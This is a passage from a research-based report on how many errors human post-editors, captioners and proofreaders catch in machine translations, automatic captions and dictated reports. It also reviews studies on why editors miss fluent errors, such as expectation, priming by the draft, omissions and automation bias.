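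The annotation software used for these counts allowed only one error per stretch of text, and where there were several, the annotator generally chose the grammatical one. A wrong word inside an ungrammatical phrase was therefore not counted until an editor had fixed the grammar, which must be why terminology errors appear to rise from 0 to 14. This means Comparin and Mendes probably undercounted the accuracy errors in the drafts, and editors caught somewhat more than 77% of them. The rule may explain some of the gap between accuracy and fluency, but probably not all of it, because QE4PE's ordinary major errors show a similar gap without the rule.

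### Why 44% and 85% can both be right

The mix of errors is the simplest explanation for the difference between the Unbabel and QE4PE results, though it can't explain all of it. More than three quarters of the errors in Unbabel's drafts were fluency errors, while most of the errors seeded in QE4PE were errors of meaning in sentences that read well. But Unbabel's editors removed 77% of the accuracy errors too.

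Editors can notice many accuracy errors without looking at the source, such as an English word left in an Italian sentence or a clumsy literal translation. But they can catch several of QE4PE's seeded errors, such as the swapped numbers and the missing "no", only by comparing the translation with the English. Errors in names are also hard to spot without the source, and Unbabel's editors did worst on them.

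How the errors were counted also affects the results. Researchers can count every seeded error that remains because they know where they put them, but Comparin and Mendes relied on one annotator per text to find the errors that editors had missed. If these annotators found every error in the drafts but missed 30% of those in the edited texts, as the annotators of the hospital notes may have done, about 243 errors actually remained, and the reduction was 78%.

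*Machine Translation and Post-Editing* reports catch rates between these extremes for ordinary errors in French translations of 24 scientific abstracts about language technology. Researchers in that field correctly fixed 255 of 353 machine errors, or 72%. A group of translators, linguists and students fixed 194 of 358, or 54%. Many of the errors were wrong technical terms, which a specialist notices at once. The researchers were also encouraged to edit their own papers, so they knew what the text was supposed to mean. The comparison is weak evidence about translators in general, because the second group had only four people and all of its critical errors were in one text by one person.

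The best estimate is that unaided professionals catch a little more than half of the serious errors in sentences that otherwise read well. They catch about nine in ten of the errors that make a sentence read badly. The overall catch rate depends largely on how many of each kind the draft contains.

### What the remaining errors look like

*A detailed investigation of Bias Errors in Post-editing of MT output* (Picinini and Ueffing, 2017) describes an eBay study of machine errors that a post-editor had accepted. A translator edited Portuguese machine translations of English product descriptions, and a second linguist then prepared a perfect version of each. The researchers found 270 accepted errors in 14,986 words, or 18 per 1,000 words. Their rule of thumb for a high-quality translation was no more than two errors per 1,000 words.

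More errors remained than the researchers counted, because they excluded passages that the editor had skipped or rushed and errors that the editor had tried and failed to fix. They found the skipped passages by plotting how much of the text had changed over each run of 30 segments and looking for dips. They didn't count the errors in the drafts, so the study gives no catch rate.

The largest groups were plain mistranslations (56) and words with more than one meaning (54). In a phrase about publications "of benefit to the bar", meaning the legal profession, the Portuguese used the word for a bar that serves drinks. "Neck pain" became throat pain, and "parent and child" became father and son. Each mistake leaves a readable Portuguese sentence. Picinini and Ueffing call these "bias errors" because they think the machine's suggestion misled the editor. It may have in many cases, but an editor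 who didn't know the technical meaning of "focal length" might have got it wrong anyway. Without a from-scratch translation for comparison, nobody can say how many errors the machine's wording caused. The results also come from one editor and an older type of translation system.

If editors miss such errors because they judge a translation by how it reads, they should do badly when they can't see the original. In *On the correctness of machine translation*, Koponen and Salmi (2015) asked 48 students to correct Finnish machine translations of two English newspaper articles without seeing the English. Of the 1,036 sentences the students edited, 49.8% ended up with the right meaning.

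That figure overstates how well the students did, because some of the sentences already had the right meaning before editing. They were given a sentence with the wrong meaning about 1,080 times, including those they marked as unintelligible or left alone. They corrected the meaning 303 times, or 28%. Their edits also changed the meaning of 60 sentences from right to wrong.

Whether the students could fix an error depended on the clues left in the text. Eleven of 12 recovered the meaning of a sentence saying that a spider "turned out to be quite common", where only the ending of "common" was wrong. They could also work out from general knowledge that a factory director had tried to ban people from bringing in phones, not to ban the phones themselves from entering. But nobody could recover a missing phrase. One draft reduced people who are given unlimited cheap or free calls to people who "are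 called", and none of the students changed those words because nothing in the Finnish suggested that they were wrong. Another draft turned "decade and a half" into "quite a decade", and no one guessed that the original meant 15 years.

An editor who can see the source but doesn't check a particular sentence against it is in much the same position as these students. That would explain how half of the unaided QE4PE editors left in a sentence that meant the opposite of the English beside it.

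### Needless and harmful edits

Editors also change text that was right. In a pilot study, *Post-editing quality*, Koponen and Salmi (2017) examined every word that five translation students changed in a 385-word news text. The students had the source text and were told to do light post-editing. Of their 679 edits, 91% were correct, but 235 of the correct edits were unnecessary. Another 36 unnecessary edits replaced a correct word with an error.

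The students correctly made 377 necessary edits, tried and failed at 20, and overlooked 36. That is a catch rate of 87%, close to the Unbabel figure, and most of the errors they overlooked were again language errors that did not necessarily affect the meaning. Leaving aside a few edits that were partly necessary, 92 wrong words remained in the five finished texts, and the students had introduced 36 of them (39%).

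The student who edited least changed 89 words and had the highest share of edits that were both correct and necessary, but also accounted for more than half of the overlooked errors. The student who edited most changed 169 words and introduced the most new errors. With five people this could be chance, but it would also fit if some editors change text whenever they are in doubt and others leave it alone.

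An earlier doctoral thesis, *Translating the post-editor* (de Almeida, 2013), found a similar pattern in translations into two Romance languages. According to Koponen and Salmi, post-editors failed to make essential changes in 11 to 15% of the cases analysed and introduced new errors in about 5%. In another 16 to 25%, they changed acceptable machine wording to suit their preferences. If these percentages are all shares of the same total, which their summary doesn't make entirely clear, the editors made roughly 80 to 85% of the essential changes.

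Needless edits usually only waste time, but a substantial minority introduce errors. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, the subject experts changed text that was already correct 132 times and introduced an error in 33 of those cases (25%). The translators did so 75 times and introduced 26 errors (35%). Errors the editors had created themselves made up a quarter of those left in the experts' versions and 14% of those left in the translators' versions.

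People also make unnecessary or harmful changes to fluent drafts from language models. In *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation* (Mihalache and Varela Salinas, 2026), 20 students edited ChatGPT's Spanish translation of a 127-word German text on inflation. Of the 132 instances annotated, 28% were acceptable wording that a student had replaced with other acceptable wording, 21% were errors that students had introduced, and 51% were ChatGPT's own errors. The coding scheme included ChatGPT errors that the students had corrected, so the 51% isn't the share they missed. Eight of the 20 students had no annotated problems. The students' German was only intermediate, which must have made it harder for them to judge whether a smooth Spanish sentence was right.

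## What survives when people correct captions?

In a 2025 experiment with live captions, groups of three people left about two thirds of the word errors uncorrected. Professional live captioners produce much better finished captions, which usually score 98 to 99% on a scale that weights errors by severity, but studies of their work don't record how many errors they removed. People who correct recorded captions can pause and replay the audio. Even so, when students corrected lecture captions in two rounds, they made about one edit in the second round for every seven in the first.

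### Live and recorded captions

Broadcasters normally prepare captions for recorded programmes in advance, so an editor can check them against the sound before broadcast. Live captions go out within seconds. Ofcom, the UK's broadcasting regulator, described prepared captions as generally good in *The quality of live subtitling* (2013) and the problems with live ones as "an order of magnitude greater". It based this on complaints and discussions with viewers and broadcasters, not on a count of errors.

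Some recorded programmes get live captions because producers deliver them too late for anyone to caption them in advance. Ofcom was concerned that this happened to a significant number of programmes, according to BBC News' *Live TV subtitling is 'too slow', Ofcom says*.

The errors that remain can mislead viewers who depend on captions. *Lost in Transcription* (Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman, 2026) found that subtitle errors also lowered viewers' ratings of the speaker and the content. *HTEC* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023) points out that errors in transcripts can carry over into speech-recognition software trained on those transcripts.

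### How respeakers work

A respeaker usually spends about an hour preparing for a programme, partly by adding names and specialist terms to the software's vocabulary. As Ofcom describes it, the live work then goes as follows:

1. The respeaker listens to the programme through headphones, normally on a direct feed that runs a few seconds ahead of the broadcast.
2. If the full text would make the captions too late or too fast to read, the respeaker shortens it.
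3. The respeaker repeats the text into a microphone, speaking the punctuation aloud ("full stop").
4. Speech recognition software, which the respeaker has trained on their own voice, turns this into text on a screen.
5. The respeaker can edit the text before it goes out.

Errors can enter at several of these steps, and some are easier than others for the respeaker to catch in the last step. If the software writes "He's a buy you bull asset" for "He's a valuable asset", a respeaker who glances at the screen will probably notice. If it writes "15%" for "50%", the sentence looks fine, and the respeaker has to remember the figure while listening to the next sentence. An important omission in the second step leaves no wrong word to notice.

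Correction can also make captions worse. Lambourne, a subtitling researcher at Leeds Beckett University, observes that even deciding whether an error is worth correcting shifts the respeaker's concentration, which can cause another error or make the respeaker fall behind and omit what comes next. Romero-Fresco adds in *Response to "The Quality of Live Subtitling"* that respeakers sometimes delay the captions by correcting minor errors they should have left on the screen.

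### The NER score

Romero-Fresco is also one of the two researchers who developed the NER model, the usual way of scoring live captions. Its formula is:

**NER score = (N − E − R) ÷ N × 100**

*N* is the number of words, *E* is the total deduction for edition errors and *R* is the total deduction for recognition errors. Edition errors are the captioner's own, mostly omissions of information that viewers needed. Recognition errors come from the software misrecognizing speech. The deduction is 0.25 points for a minor error, 0.5 for a standard error and 1 for a serious error. There is no deduction for shortening that leaves out nothing important.

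The usual pass mark is 98%, so a clip of 1,000 words can lose 20 points and still pass. It might have 40 minor errors (10 points), 16 standard errors (8 points) and two serious errors (2 points). It would get the same score with 80 minor errors alone or 20 serious errors alone. At 180 words a minute, 20 serious errors would mean a false but believable statement about every 17 seconds.

The score also depends on which words count towards *N*. *Using ASR Tools to Produce Automatic Subtitles for TV Broadcasting* (Davitti, Sandrelli and colleagues, 2024) defines *N* as the number of respoken words, but a University of Melbourne guide uses the number of words in the original speech. Suppose a respeaker condenses 1,000 spoken words to 600 and loses 15 points. The captions fail with 97.5% under the first definition but pass with 98.5% under the second.

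In real captions, serious errors are so rare compared with minor ones that they barely affect the score. The captioning company Vitac commissioned the 2020 comparison mentioned earlier, which used three ten-minute clips and two versions each of captions by stenographers, respeakers and software. Romero-Fresco and Fresno report its results and those of a similar 2021 comparison between captions that people had produced for 30 minutes of American television and software's captions for the same material. The last column below gives their error totals multiplied by the percentage they classed as serious.

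| Captions | NER score | All errors | Serious errors, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020: stenographers | 99.1% | 307 | 12 |
| 2020: respeakers | 98.6% | 438 | 13 |
| 2020: software alone | 96.3% | 1,295 | 13 |
| 2021: people, as broadcast | 99.4% | 89 | 2 |
| 2021: software alone | 96.3% | 606 | 18 |

In 2020, the three kinds of captions had about the same number of serious errors, even though the stenographers' captions scored "very good" and the software's failed. The software's captions had about 13 serious errors (the published percentages are rounded, so the total could be from 7 to 19), and removing all 13 would have raised their score by only about a tenth of a percentage point. In 2021, the software made about nine times as many serious errors as the people did, yet its score was the same as the year before.

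The 2021 captions came from well-known programmes, including the Super Bowl, and Romero-Fresco and Fresno think very experienced captioners probably produced them. Together, the two comparisons suggest that people can produce captions with far fewer serious errors than software does, but that a high NER score doesn't prove they have.

Romero-Fresco warned Ofcom that respeakers often avoid serious errors but omit a lot, so captions could do well on a count of serious errors alone and still be poor. Viewers need both figures, but most published results give only the combined score.

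### How accurate are professional live captions?

Between 2013 and 2015, Ofcom required the BBC, ITV, Channel 4, Channel 5 and Sky to measure samples of their own live captions, and reviewers at the University of Roehampton checked the results. The samples covered 300 programmes and 78,000 captions, according to Romero-Fresco's *Accessing communication* (2016). Respeakers produced most of the captions. The average NER score was 98.4%, although Romero-Fresco and Fresno also give it as 98.3% in the same article.

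A score of 98.4% means a loss of 1.6 points per 100 words. If the mix of minor, standard and serious errors matched that in Vitac's respoken captions, that loss equals about five errors per 100 words.

The average also doesn't show that about a quarter of programmes fell short of 98% accuracy in each sample. Ofcom reported that 76% reached it in late 2013, 74% in spring 2014 and 77% in late 2014. Many of the programmes that did reach it had captions that were hard to read. When the reviewers counted captions faster than 200 words a minute as errors, 68% of the programmes in the late 2014 sample dropped below 98%.

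Respeakers also had little spare time to correct more errors. Ofcom recommended a delay of no more than three seconds between speech and caption, but the average was 5.6 seconds in the final round, according to The Limping Chicken's *Ofcom publishes fourth report into live subtitles, saying delay is too long* (2015). Broadcasters in Belgium and the Netherlands routinely delay live programmes briefly, which lets the captions catch up and gives captioners more time. Most British broadcasters had not tried this.

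The largest comparison of human and automatic live captions in English is Romero-Fresco and Fresno's 2023 study in the journal LANS-TTS. It covers about 17,000 captions from 2018 to 2022. Besides the two comparisons in the table above, it includes a British test and a set of Canadian broadcasters' reports.

The British test used eight clips from Sky. Respeakers averaged 97%, below the pass mark, and software averaged 95.7%. Respeakers scored below 94% on two sports clips, which pulled their average down. Speech in half of the clips ran at more than 210 words a minute, and the respeakers cut 39% of the words to keep up. Most of what viewers lost therefore never appeared in the software's text. Of the respeakers' 587 errors, 82% were edition errors and only 18% were recognition errors that they had failed to correct.

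Without punctuation errors, the software's average rose to 97.3%, slightly above the respeakers' 97%. The comparison is uneven because the respeakers' score still included any punctuation errors they made.

In Canada, where broadcasters' captions must be at least 98% accurate, captions by people averaged 98.9% in reports covering 2019 to 2021. About 60% of the automatic samples failed. But two broadcasters that used only automatic captions passed in 52 of 55 samples in the second year, after their staff improved the software's vocabulary, mostly by adding local names and other words likely to come up on air. The broadcasters chose which samples to report, and some had trained their own employees to score them, so the Canadian figures may overstate the captions' accuracy.

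Software has improved since then. In tests that Romero-Fresco and Fresno presented in 2023, two newer systems, Whisper and Ursa, scored 99.1 to 99.9% on speeches and interviews with good sound. That is at least as good as most professional captioners' work, though the tests didn't include sports commentary or noisy studios.

None of these studies gives a catch rate, because researchers scored the respeakers' finished captions and did not keep the software's uncorrected text. Automatic captions of the same programme can't stand in for that missing draft, because the respeaker's software transcribed one familiar voice in a quiet room, often speaking fewer words than were said in the programme. In the Vitac comparison, automatic captions had 22 errors a minute and respoken captions had seven. The difference doesn't measure how many errors respeakers caught, because their drafts probably had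 far fewer than 22 errors a minute, and four of the seven that remained were edition errors.

### Correcting automatic captions live

The missing "before" figure is available for the experiment in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*. Sixty people without professional captioning experience, mostly computer science students, worked in 20 groups of three. Each group watched a ten-minute German science video at normal speed while an automatic transcript appeared word by word beside it. Group members could all edit the text at once, but they could not pause the video or talk to each other.

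The researchers measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Unlike the NER score, it counts every error equally. The rate was 9.3% in the draft and averaged 6.2% after correction, ranging from 5.2% to 7.4% across groups. The video had 1,381 words, so the draft contained about 128 errors and the corrected versions an average of about 86. Three people working together removed a net four or so errors a minute.

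That is a net reduction of 33%, since the researchers didn't count new errors separately. Hospital typists in the study by Zhou and colleagues removed 94%, but they were professionals and could replay the recording, so time pressure alone doesn't explain the gap.

More time did not clearly reduce errors. In some groups, one editor heard the sound 10 seconds late and another 20 seconds late, so that they could correct what the first editor had missed. These groups had an error rate of 6.5%, against 6.2% for groups without delays. Groups in which two people took turns and a third proofread 10 seconds behind did best, at 5.8%. But each arrangement had only five groups, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

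*Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* suggests that the captions may have improved by more than 33% in practice, because people tend to correct the errors that matter most. The experiment offers little support for this. The editors fixed some punctuation and capitalisation despite instructions to ignore both, but this doesn't show that they found the wrong words that changed the meaning. Nobody classified the errors by severity, so the catch rate for serious errors could be higher or lower than the overall rate.

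It may have been lower. The editors afterwards answered an average of four questions about the video correctly, compared with 5.5 for 15 people who had only watched it. Thirty-three of the editors said they could not follow the content at all, and 22 commented that they had been listening and reading for errors, not for meaning. Someone who isn't following the content can still spot a nonsense word but is less likely to notice a plausible sentence that contradicts what the speaker said a minute earlier. The draft on the screen can also influence what an editor hears.

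To find out how accurate captions need to be, the researchers showed the same video to 25 deaf and hard-of-hearing people in three focus groups. Its four parts had captions with word error rates of about 2, 5, 10 and 15%. Participants found the two more accurate parts significantly easier to understand than the other two. They never saw the corrected captions, which had a word error rate of 6.2%. The researchers inferred that readers would rate those captions positively because 6.2% is close to 5%, but it also lies between 5%, which participants liked, and 10%, which they rated significantly lower.

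The participants also cared about things that the word error rate leaves out. They rated punctuation and capital letters almost as important as word accuracy, and several were more forgiving of mistakes made by people than by software.

### Two rounds on recorded lectures

Captions for recorded programmes ought to be easier to correct, but there is less evidence about how many errors remain after editing. Davitti and colleagues tested two speech recognition tools on an English talk show and an Italian-dubbed film, and none of the automatic captions reached 98%. They wanted to know how much editing the captions would need, but nobody edited them, so there is no catch rate from this study either.

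In *Exploring collaborative caption editing to augment video-based learning* (Bhavya, Chen and colleagues, 2022), 58 students on a text-mining course at an American university edited automatic captions for 89 lecture videos in return for extra credit. Each video lasted about 12 minutes and had two editors. The first had two weeks to correct the captions, and the second then had two weeks to fix any remaining errors.

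First editors made 7,467 edits and second editors 1,021. If each edit corrected one error, the first editors caught at most 88% of the errors that the two rounds found. Their true catch rate was lower, because the second editors will have missed some errors too. How much lower depends on how thorough the second editors were:

| Share of remaining errors that second editors caught | First editors' catch rate | Errors left after both rounds |
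|---|---|---|
| All | 88% | 0 |
| Half | 79% | about 1,000 |
| 29%, like the physicians who checked typists' work | 68% | about 2,500 |

These are only illustrations, because the researchers had no correct transcript to compare the captions with. Some edits were stylistic, and they classed 174 of the study's edits as typing mistakes, apparently the students' own.

The first row is certainly too optimistic. In interviews, most second editors said they had trusted the first editor's work. They played the videos at one and a half or two times normal speed, seldom paused to listen again, and felt less responsible for the result. They also wanted to be surer of an error before changing it. One explained, "I don't want to step on someone else's toes."

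The proportions of edits to technical terms and to ordinary language were similar in both rounds. However, 33% of second editors' edits to symbols, equations and abbreviations changed a single symbol, compared with 24% of first editors'. Many of these were numbers, such as ".9" where the lecturer had said "9". First editors evidently missed some wrong numbers, which look as natural in a caption as the right ones. Translators in Sarti and colleagues' experiment also missed some wrong and swapped numbers.

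Some first editors marked words they couldn't make out as "[INAUDIBLE]", and in two cases the next editor filled in the gap. Such marks help only with errors the first editor noticed.

### When a draft costs more time than it saves

A draft can contain so many errors that typing the text from scratch is quicker. For *The effects of automatic speech recognition quality on human transcription latency* (2016), Gaur, Lasecki and colleagues timed online workers as they produced transcripts from drafts of varying quality. Starting from the software's text was slower than typing from scratch unless its word error rate was below about 30%. They also warned that transcribers may not realise when a draft is too poor to be worth correcting.

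Automatic drafts of clear speech in major languages now mostly have error rates below that 30% threshold. The 9.3% draft in the German experiment was an average result from ten speech recognition models. But a rate below the threshold doesn't guarantee that a draft will save time, because some errors take much longer to fix than others.

Papadopoulou, Zaretskaya and Mitkov (2021), in *Benchmarking ASR Systems Based on Post-Editing Effort and Error Analysis*, had one editor correct four speech recognition systems' transcripts of two 15-minute talks. Amazon's transcripts had 627 errors and took 106 minutes to correct. Otter's had only 463 but took 143 minutes, nearly five times the length of the talks. The exact times mean little because a single editor worked through the same talks four times, but the researchers plausibly attribute Otter's longer time to its many errors in punctuation and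 sentence breaks, and to one segment of more than 5,000 characters.

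## Why do editors miss errors?

Doctors and translators are both more likely to leave in an error that reads well than one that looks wrong. There are several possible reasons. People tend to read what they expect to read, and a draft can change what they hear in a recording. An omission leaves nothing on the page to notice. Editors may also trust the software too much or run short of time. Some research supports each explanation, but few of the experiments involved editing a machine draft. Most used related tasks, such as reading single sentences, transcribing unclear audio or checking spreadsheets.

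### Readers see what they expect

People can miss an error while looking straight at it. Huang and Staub (2021), in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?*, describe experiments in which adults read sentences one at a time while a camera tracked their eyes. After some sentences, the researchers asked whether anything had been wrong. Readers almost never objected to a correct sentence, but they often accepted a faulty one:

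| Error | Example | How often readers noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated noun | "jumped off the swing swing" | about 90% |
| Neighbouring words swapped | "The boy on sat the school bus" | about 86% |
| Missing "the" | "jumped off swing" | 67% |
| Repeated "the" | "jumped off the the swing" | 46% |

Skimming doesn't explain these misses. Even when readers looked directly at both copies of "the", they noticed the repetition only 66% of the time. When readers missed it, the researchers could detect no difference between their eye movements and those of people reading a correct sentence. Slower readers noticed somewhat more errors, but reading speed accounted for only about 7% of the variation between people for repeated words and 12% for swapped words (correlations of 0.26 and 0.34).

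Huang and Staub think that readers probably work out what the writer must have meant and take in that meaning instead of the actual words. On this theory, the probability a reader gives to a possible meaning is proportional to:

**P(the writer meant it) × P(it would come out as these words)**

Readers tend to supply the missing "to" in "The mother gave the candle the daughter", because mothers do give candles to daughters and writers often drop small words. They are less likely to repair "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", because writers rarely add a "to" by accident. The repair must be very quick, since readers' eyes don't pause. Readers make fewer such repairs when they have met many odd sentences, so they may make more as drafts improve and errors become rarer.

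These studies tested reading, but the theory suggests that people should find it especially hard to edit their own words. A radiologist who dictated "no fracture" knows what the report is meant to say, so the first factor is close to 1 and they may read a "no" that isn't there.

In 1993, psychologists tested something close to self-editing. Students spent 30 minutes writing an essay about student life and, 20 minutes later, proofread either their own essay or someone else's for errors such as "student like" for "student life". They found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar ones. But they found more errors in someone else's essay if they had first read a correct version of it. Knowing what the text should say evidently helps up to a point. After a second experiment with a two-week gap, the psychologists concluded that the problem was probably extreme familiarity rather than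 authorship itself.

A radiologist who edits a report straight after dictating it is familiar with the text, much as the students were with their own essays. Waiting should make the text less familiar, but the radiologist will also remember less of the scan and of what they meant to say.

Expectation also helps explain why wrong words are harder to find than misspellings. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008), a compilation of detection rates from research on human error, reports that proofreaders find about 85 to 95% of misspellings that aren't words, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that form another word, such as "love" for "live". A later compilation, *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016), gives somewhat lower rates of 81% for simple spelling errors and 66% for more complex ones.

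Speech recognition software normally produces real words, so most of its errors are the kind that is harder to catch. The 70% figure also covers only errors that a proofreader can find from the text alone, and many accuracy errors cannot be found that way.

### The draft changes what people hear

An editor who suspects an error in a transcript can replay the recording, but having already read the draft can change what they hear. Fraser (2018), in *'Assisting' listeners to hear words that aren't there*, tested this with a minute of very indistinct audio from a secret recording used in a murder trial. Seventy-six people listened as often as they liked and wrote down what they heard. Only one wrote "Adelaide bank account", a phrase Fraser had made up because it vaguely fitted some of the syllables. Another 19 wrote "bank account" without "Adelaide".

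Fraser then gave 37 of the listeners the full phrase and invited them to find it in the recording. Twenty-five said they definitely heard it, and the other 12 thought they did. Thirty of the 37 then wrote a new transcript, and 24 of those included the phrase. The suggestion also affected what listeners heard in other parts of the recording. In a section where 3% of listeners had originally heard the word "bank", 37% of those who wrote a new transcript now heard it.

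A less plausible suggestion had a weaker effect. The other 39 listeners listened for "At the start we made a pact", an inaccurate phrase from the police transcript that had helped to convict someone. None of the 76 had heard the phrase unprompted, but 11 of the 39 (28%) heard it in the expected place once Fraser suggested it.

Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, got a similar result with 50 students and four seconds of heavy breathing from an emergency call. A police officer had thought the caller was admitting to a shooting, but phonetics experts for both the prosecution and the defence agreed that the officer had misheard. None of the students heard the supposed admission unprompted. About half accepted it when the researchers suggested it, nearly all of them confidently. In the group given this suggestion first, all but one of those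 who had accepted it changed their minds when the researchers then suggested "I can't breathe".

The false phrase may also have made the more plausible one harder to accept. Of the 25 students who received "I can't breathe" first, 21 accepted it, compared with 17 of the 25 who had already received the false phrase. The groups were small, so the difference could be chance.

Nobody in these experiments was correcting a machine draft, and the audio was far worse than most dictation. An editor can usually tell from the recording whether a radiologist said "no". But when a word is unclear, a machine draft should be at least as persuasive as Fraser's invented phrase. Speech recognition picks words partly because they fit the sound, as "grown mass" does for "groin mass", and the experiments suggest that a wrong phrase is convincing because it fits the sound well.

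People who edit text can be similarly influenced by an answer they have already seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), people corrected the output of a parser, software that labels the grammatical structure of sentences, and the resulting annotations were of lower quality than those based on human work. This task is closer to post-editing than Fraser's experiments are, since the editors could see the sentence and the software had only suggested an analysis. But they were correcting grammatical labels, not prose, so the size of the effect may not carry over to translation.

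### Omissions leave nothing to notice

Readers in the eye-tracking experiments noticed a missing "the" more often than a repeated one, so an omission is not always harder to see than an extra word. The gap in "jumped off swing" is obvious, but an omission is difficult to see when it leaves a complete sentence, as when a "no" is deleted or a symptom is missing from a list.

The studies of editing fit this. Physicians in Zhou and colleagues' study fixed omissions much less often than nonsensical substitutions, and half of the unaided translators in Sarti and colleagues' experiment missed the deleted "no".

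If a draft still reads well despite an omission, an editor has to go through the source and check that each point is in the draft. Much everyday checking starts from the draft instead, and the editor consults the source when something looks odd. An omission that reads well never prompts that check. Radiologists who edit their own reports have a further problem, because the source is partly in their heads. If they forgot to mention a finding while dictating, they may well forget it again while editing.

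Spreadsheet research has found even lower detection rates. In Panko's 2008 compilation, inspectors find 85 to 99% of typing and pointing slips (such as a formula that refers to the wrong cell), 40 to 60% of wrong formulas, and roughly none of the errors in overall design, which include omissions. Panko calls these numbers rough. Spreadsheet inspectors often have no source text that lists everything the spreadsheet should contain, so the last figure is too pessimistic for a translator, but it may be about right for an editor who never looks at the source.

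Seeded errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones, but spreadsheet inspections also offer some reassurance that the difference is small. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), inspectors found 54 of 97 errors that people had made naturally, or 56%, and Panko puts the rate for seeded errors at 50 to 60%. The paper also tested two programs that check spreadsheets automatically. They did very badly and were weak on the same kinds of error as the inspectors.

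### Trust in the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

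This experiment tested advice on a rating and involved no drafted text. A rating is a matter of judgement, so an unsure radiologist may reasonably give some weight to a second opinion. An editor who knows they said "groin" has much less reason to defer to software that wrote "grown". The drop also combines two effects, because right advice helps readers and wrong advice harms them. If inexperienced readers would have got 60% right without advice, for example, the wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points, not 60.

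*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews AI's effects on doctors' diagnoses. It includes the mammography experiment and another in which wrong advice from a model misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

The task in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) was closer to editing, and the effects were much smaller. People checked AI-suggested labels and corrected the wrong ones. They showed only a weak tendency to under-report errors to save themselves work, and early errors had little effect on how they treated later suggestions. People with more negative attitudes to AI corrected more labels, but they also changed more labels that were already right. Distrust made them readier to intervene, but not necessarily better at recognising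 errors. More than half of the participants skipped the survey about attitudes, though, so this finding may not hold for them.

A missed error in a machine draft is weak evidence of automation bias. To show that trust in the machine caused the miss, researchers would have to test whether editors catch the same error when they believe a person wrote the text. In human text, proofreaders miss about 30% of wrong words that are correctly spelled, and the students who checked lecture captions trusted the student who had edited the captions before them. Editors would probably miss many of the same errors even if they thought a person had written the draft.

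### Time pressure and fatigue

Hurrying makes people worse at finding errors, at least in software. According to Panko's 2008 compilation, an inspector working alone finds 40 to 60% of the errors in a program, and fewer if the inspection is rushed or goes on too long. It gives no figure for the drop.

Swain and Guttman estimated in 1983 that moderately high stress doubles the error rate of experienced people on step-by-step tasks and multiplies it by five on tasks that involve diagnosis and decisions. For people with less than six months' experience, the multipliers are four and ten. Panko's 2016 paper reproduces these estimates. Editing is more like the diagnosis and decision tasks, but the multipliers can't be applied to catch rates, because failing to notice an error is different from making one.

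In the same estimates, error rates double when stress is very low. If editing follows the same pattern, editors could also miss more errors when they work in quiet conditions on an almost perfect draft.

There is little evidence from editors themselves. In the German caption experiment, the extra time that some groups had did not clearly reduce errors, and the late-afternoon errors in Cork may simply reflect when radiologists finalised most of their reports. Sánchez cites research showing that fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads make clinicians less vigilant. Those findings are about diagnosis, but the same factors plausibly affect proofreading too.

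Time pressure might also affect which errors people miss. In *Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact*, Daems, Vandepitte and colleagues (2017) logged the keystrokes and eye movements of 13 professional translators and 10 students as they post-edited newspaper articles. Changes of meaning and problems with coherence and structure were good indicators of how much effort a passage took. An editor short of time might therefore skimp on these errors and fix the quick ones, but Daems and colleagues measured effort, not how often editors missed errors.

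Visible errors may also distract people from more serious problems. Daems and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which students revising a text with many grammatical errors concentrated on the grammar and ignored larger problems. If translators do the same, they could catch more of the serious errors as machine drafts become more fluent, unless the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, outweighs this benefit.

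### Which errors could more effort catch?

More effort would catch errors in texts that nobody has properly read. Physicians who signed notes with the typist's question marks still in them could have found those gaps by reading to the end. More effort should also catch many omissions in translation, such as the deleted "no", because translators normally have the source text on their screens. More time should help editors if they use it to compare the two texts sentence by sentence.

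Effort helps less when people miss errors because they read what they expect to see. Readers who looked directly at both copies of a repeated "the" noticed the repetition more often, with detection rising from 46% to 66%, but they still missed about a third. In other experiments that Huang and Staub describe, people whose only task was to judge whether sentences were grammatical still accepted 12 to 16% of those with two words swapped. They were judging quickly, but each sentence had only five words. According to Panko, removing rush and stress lowers error rates only to a certain level, after which further improvement is small.

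Trying harder may help editors least when the draft is misleading. Fraser's listeners could replay the recording as often as they wanted, and all 37 still thought they heard the invented phrase. Writing the words down seems to have made some more sceptical, since only 80% of those who then transcribed the recording included the phrase. But Fraser and Kinoshita summarise a 2011 experiment with 190 people in which the impression persisted even after listeners saw evidence that the transcript was wrong.

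It is also hard to persuade people to make the effort. *Bias in the Loop* offered some participants extra pay for top performance, but this had no meaningful effect on how well they corrected the labels. People who want to try harder often don't know where to look. They remember the errors they fixed but don't know how many they missed, which may be one reason radiologists underestimated the errors in their own reports.

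Panko describes a study of students solving mathematical problems, who sometimes went back because they suspected a mistake and sometimes checked their work as a routine. The routine checks often found errors that the checks prompted by suspicion had missed. This suggests that routine checking might be worth the extra effort for editors too, because an editor who slows down only when something seems wrong will pass over most of the errors that read well.

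## Do fewer errors get through when the machine improves?

Fewer errors usually get through, although the final text tends to improve by less than the draft. When software makes fewer errors, editors may also catch a smaller share of them. If that share fell far enough, the finished text would get worse, but in the clearest test so far, with translation students, it fell much less than that.

### The same text with a better draft

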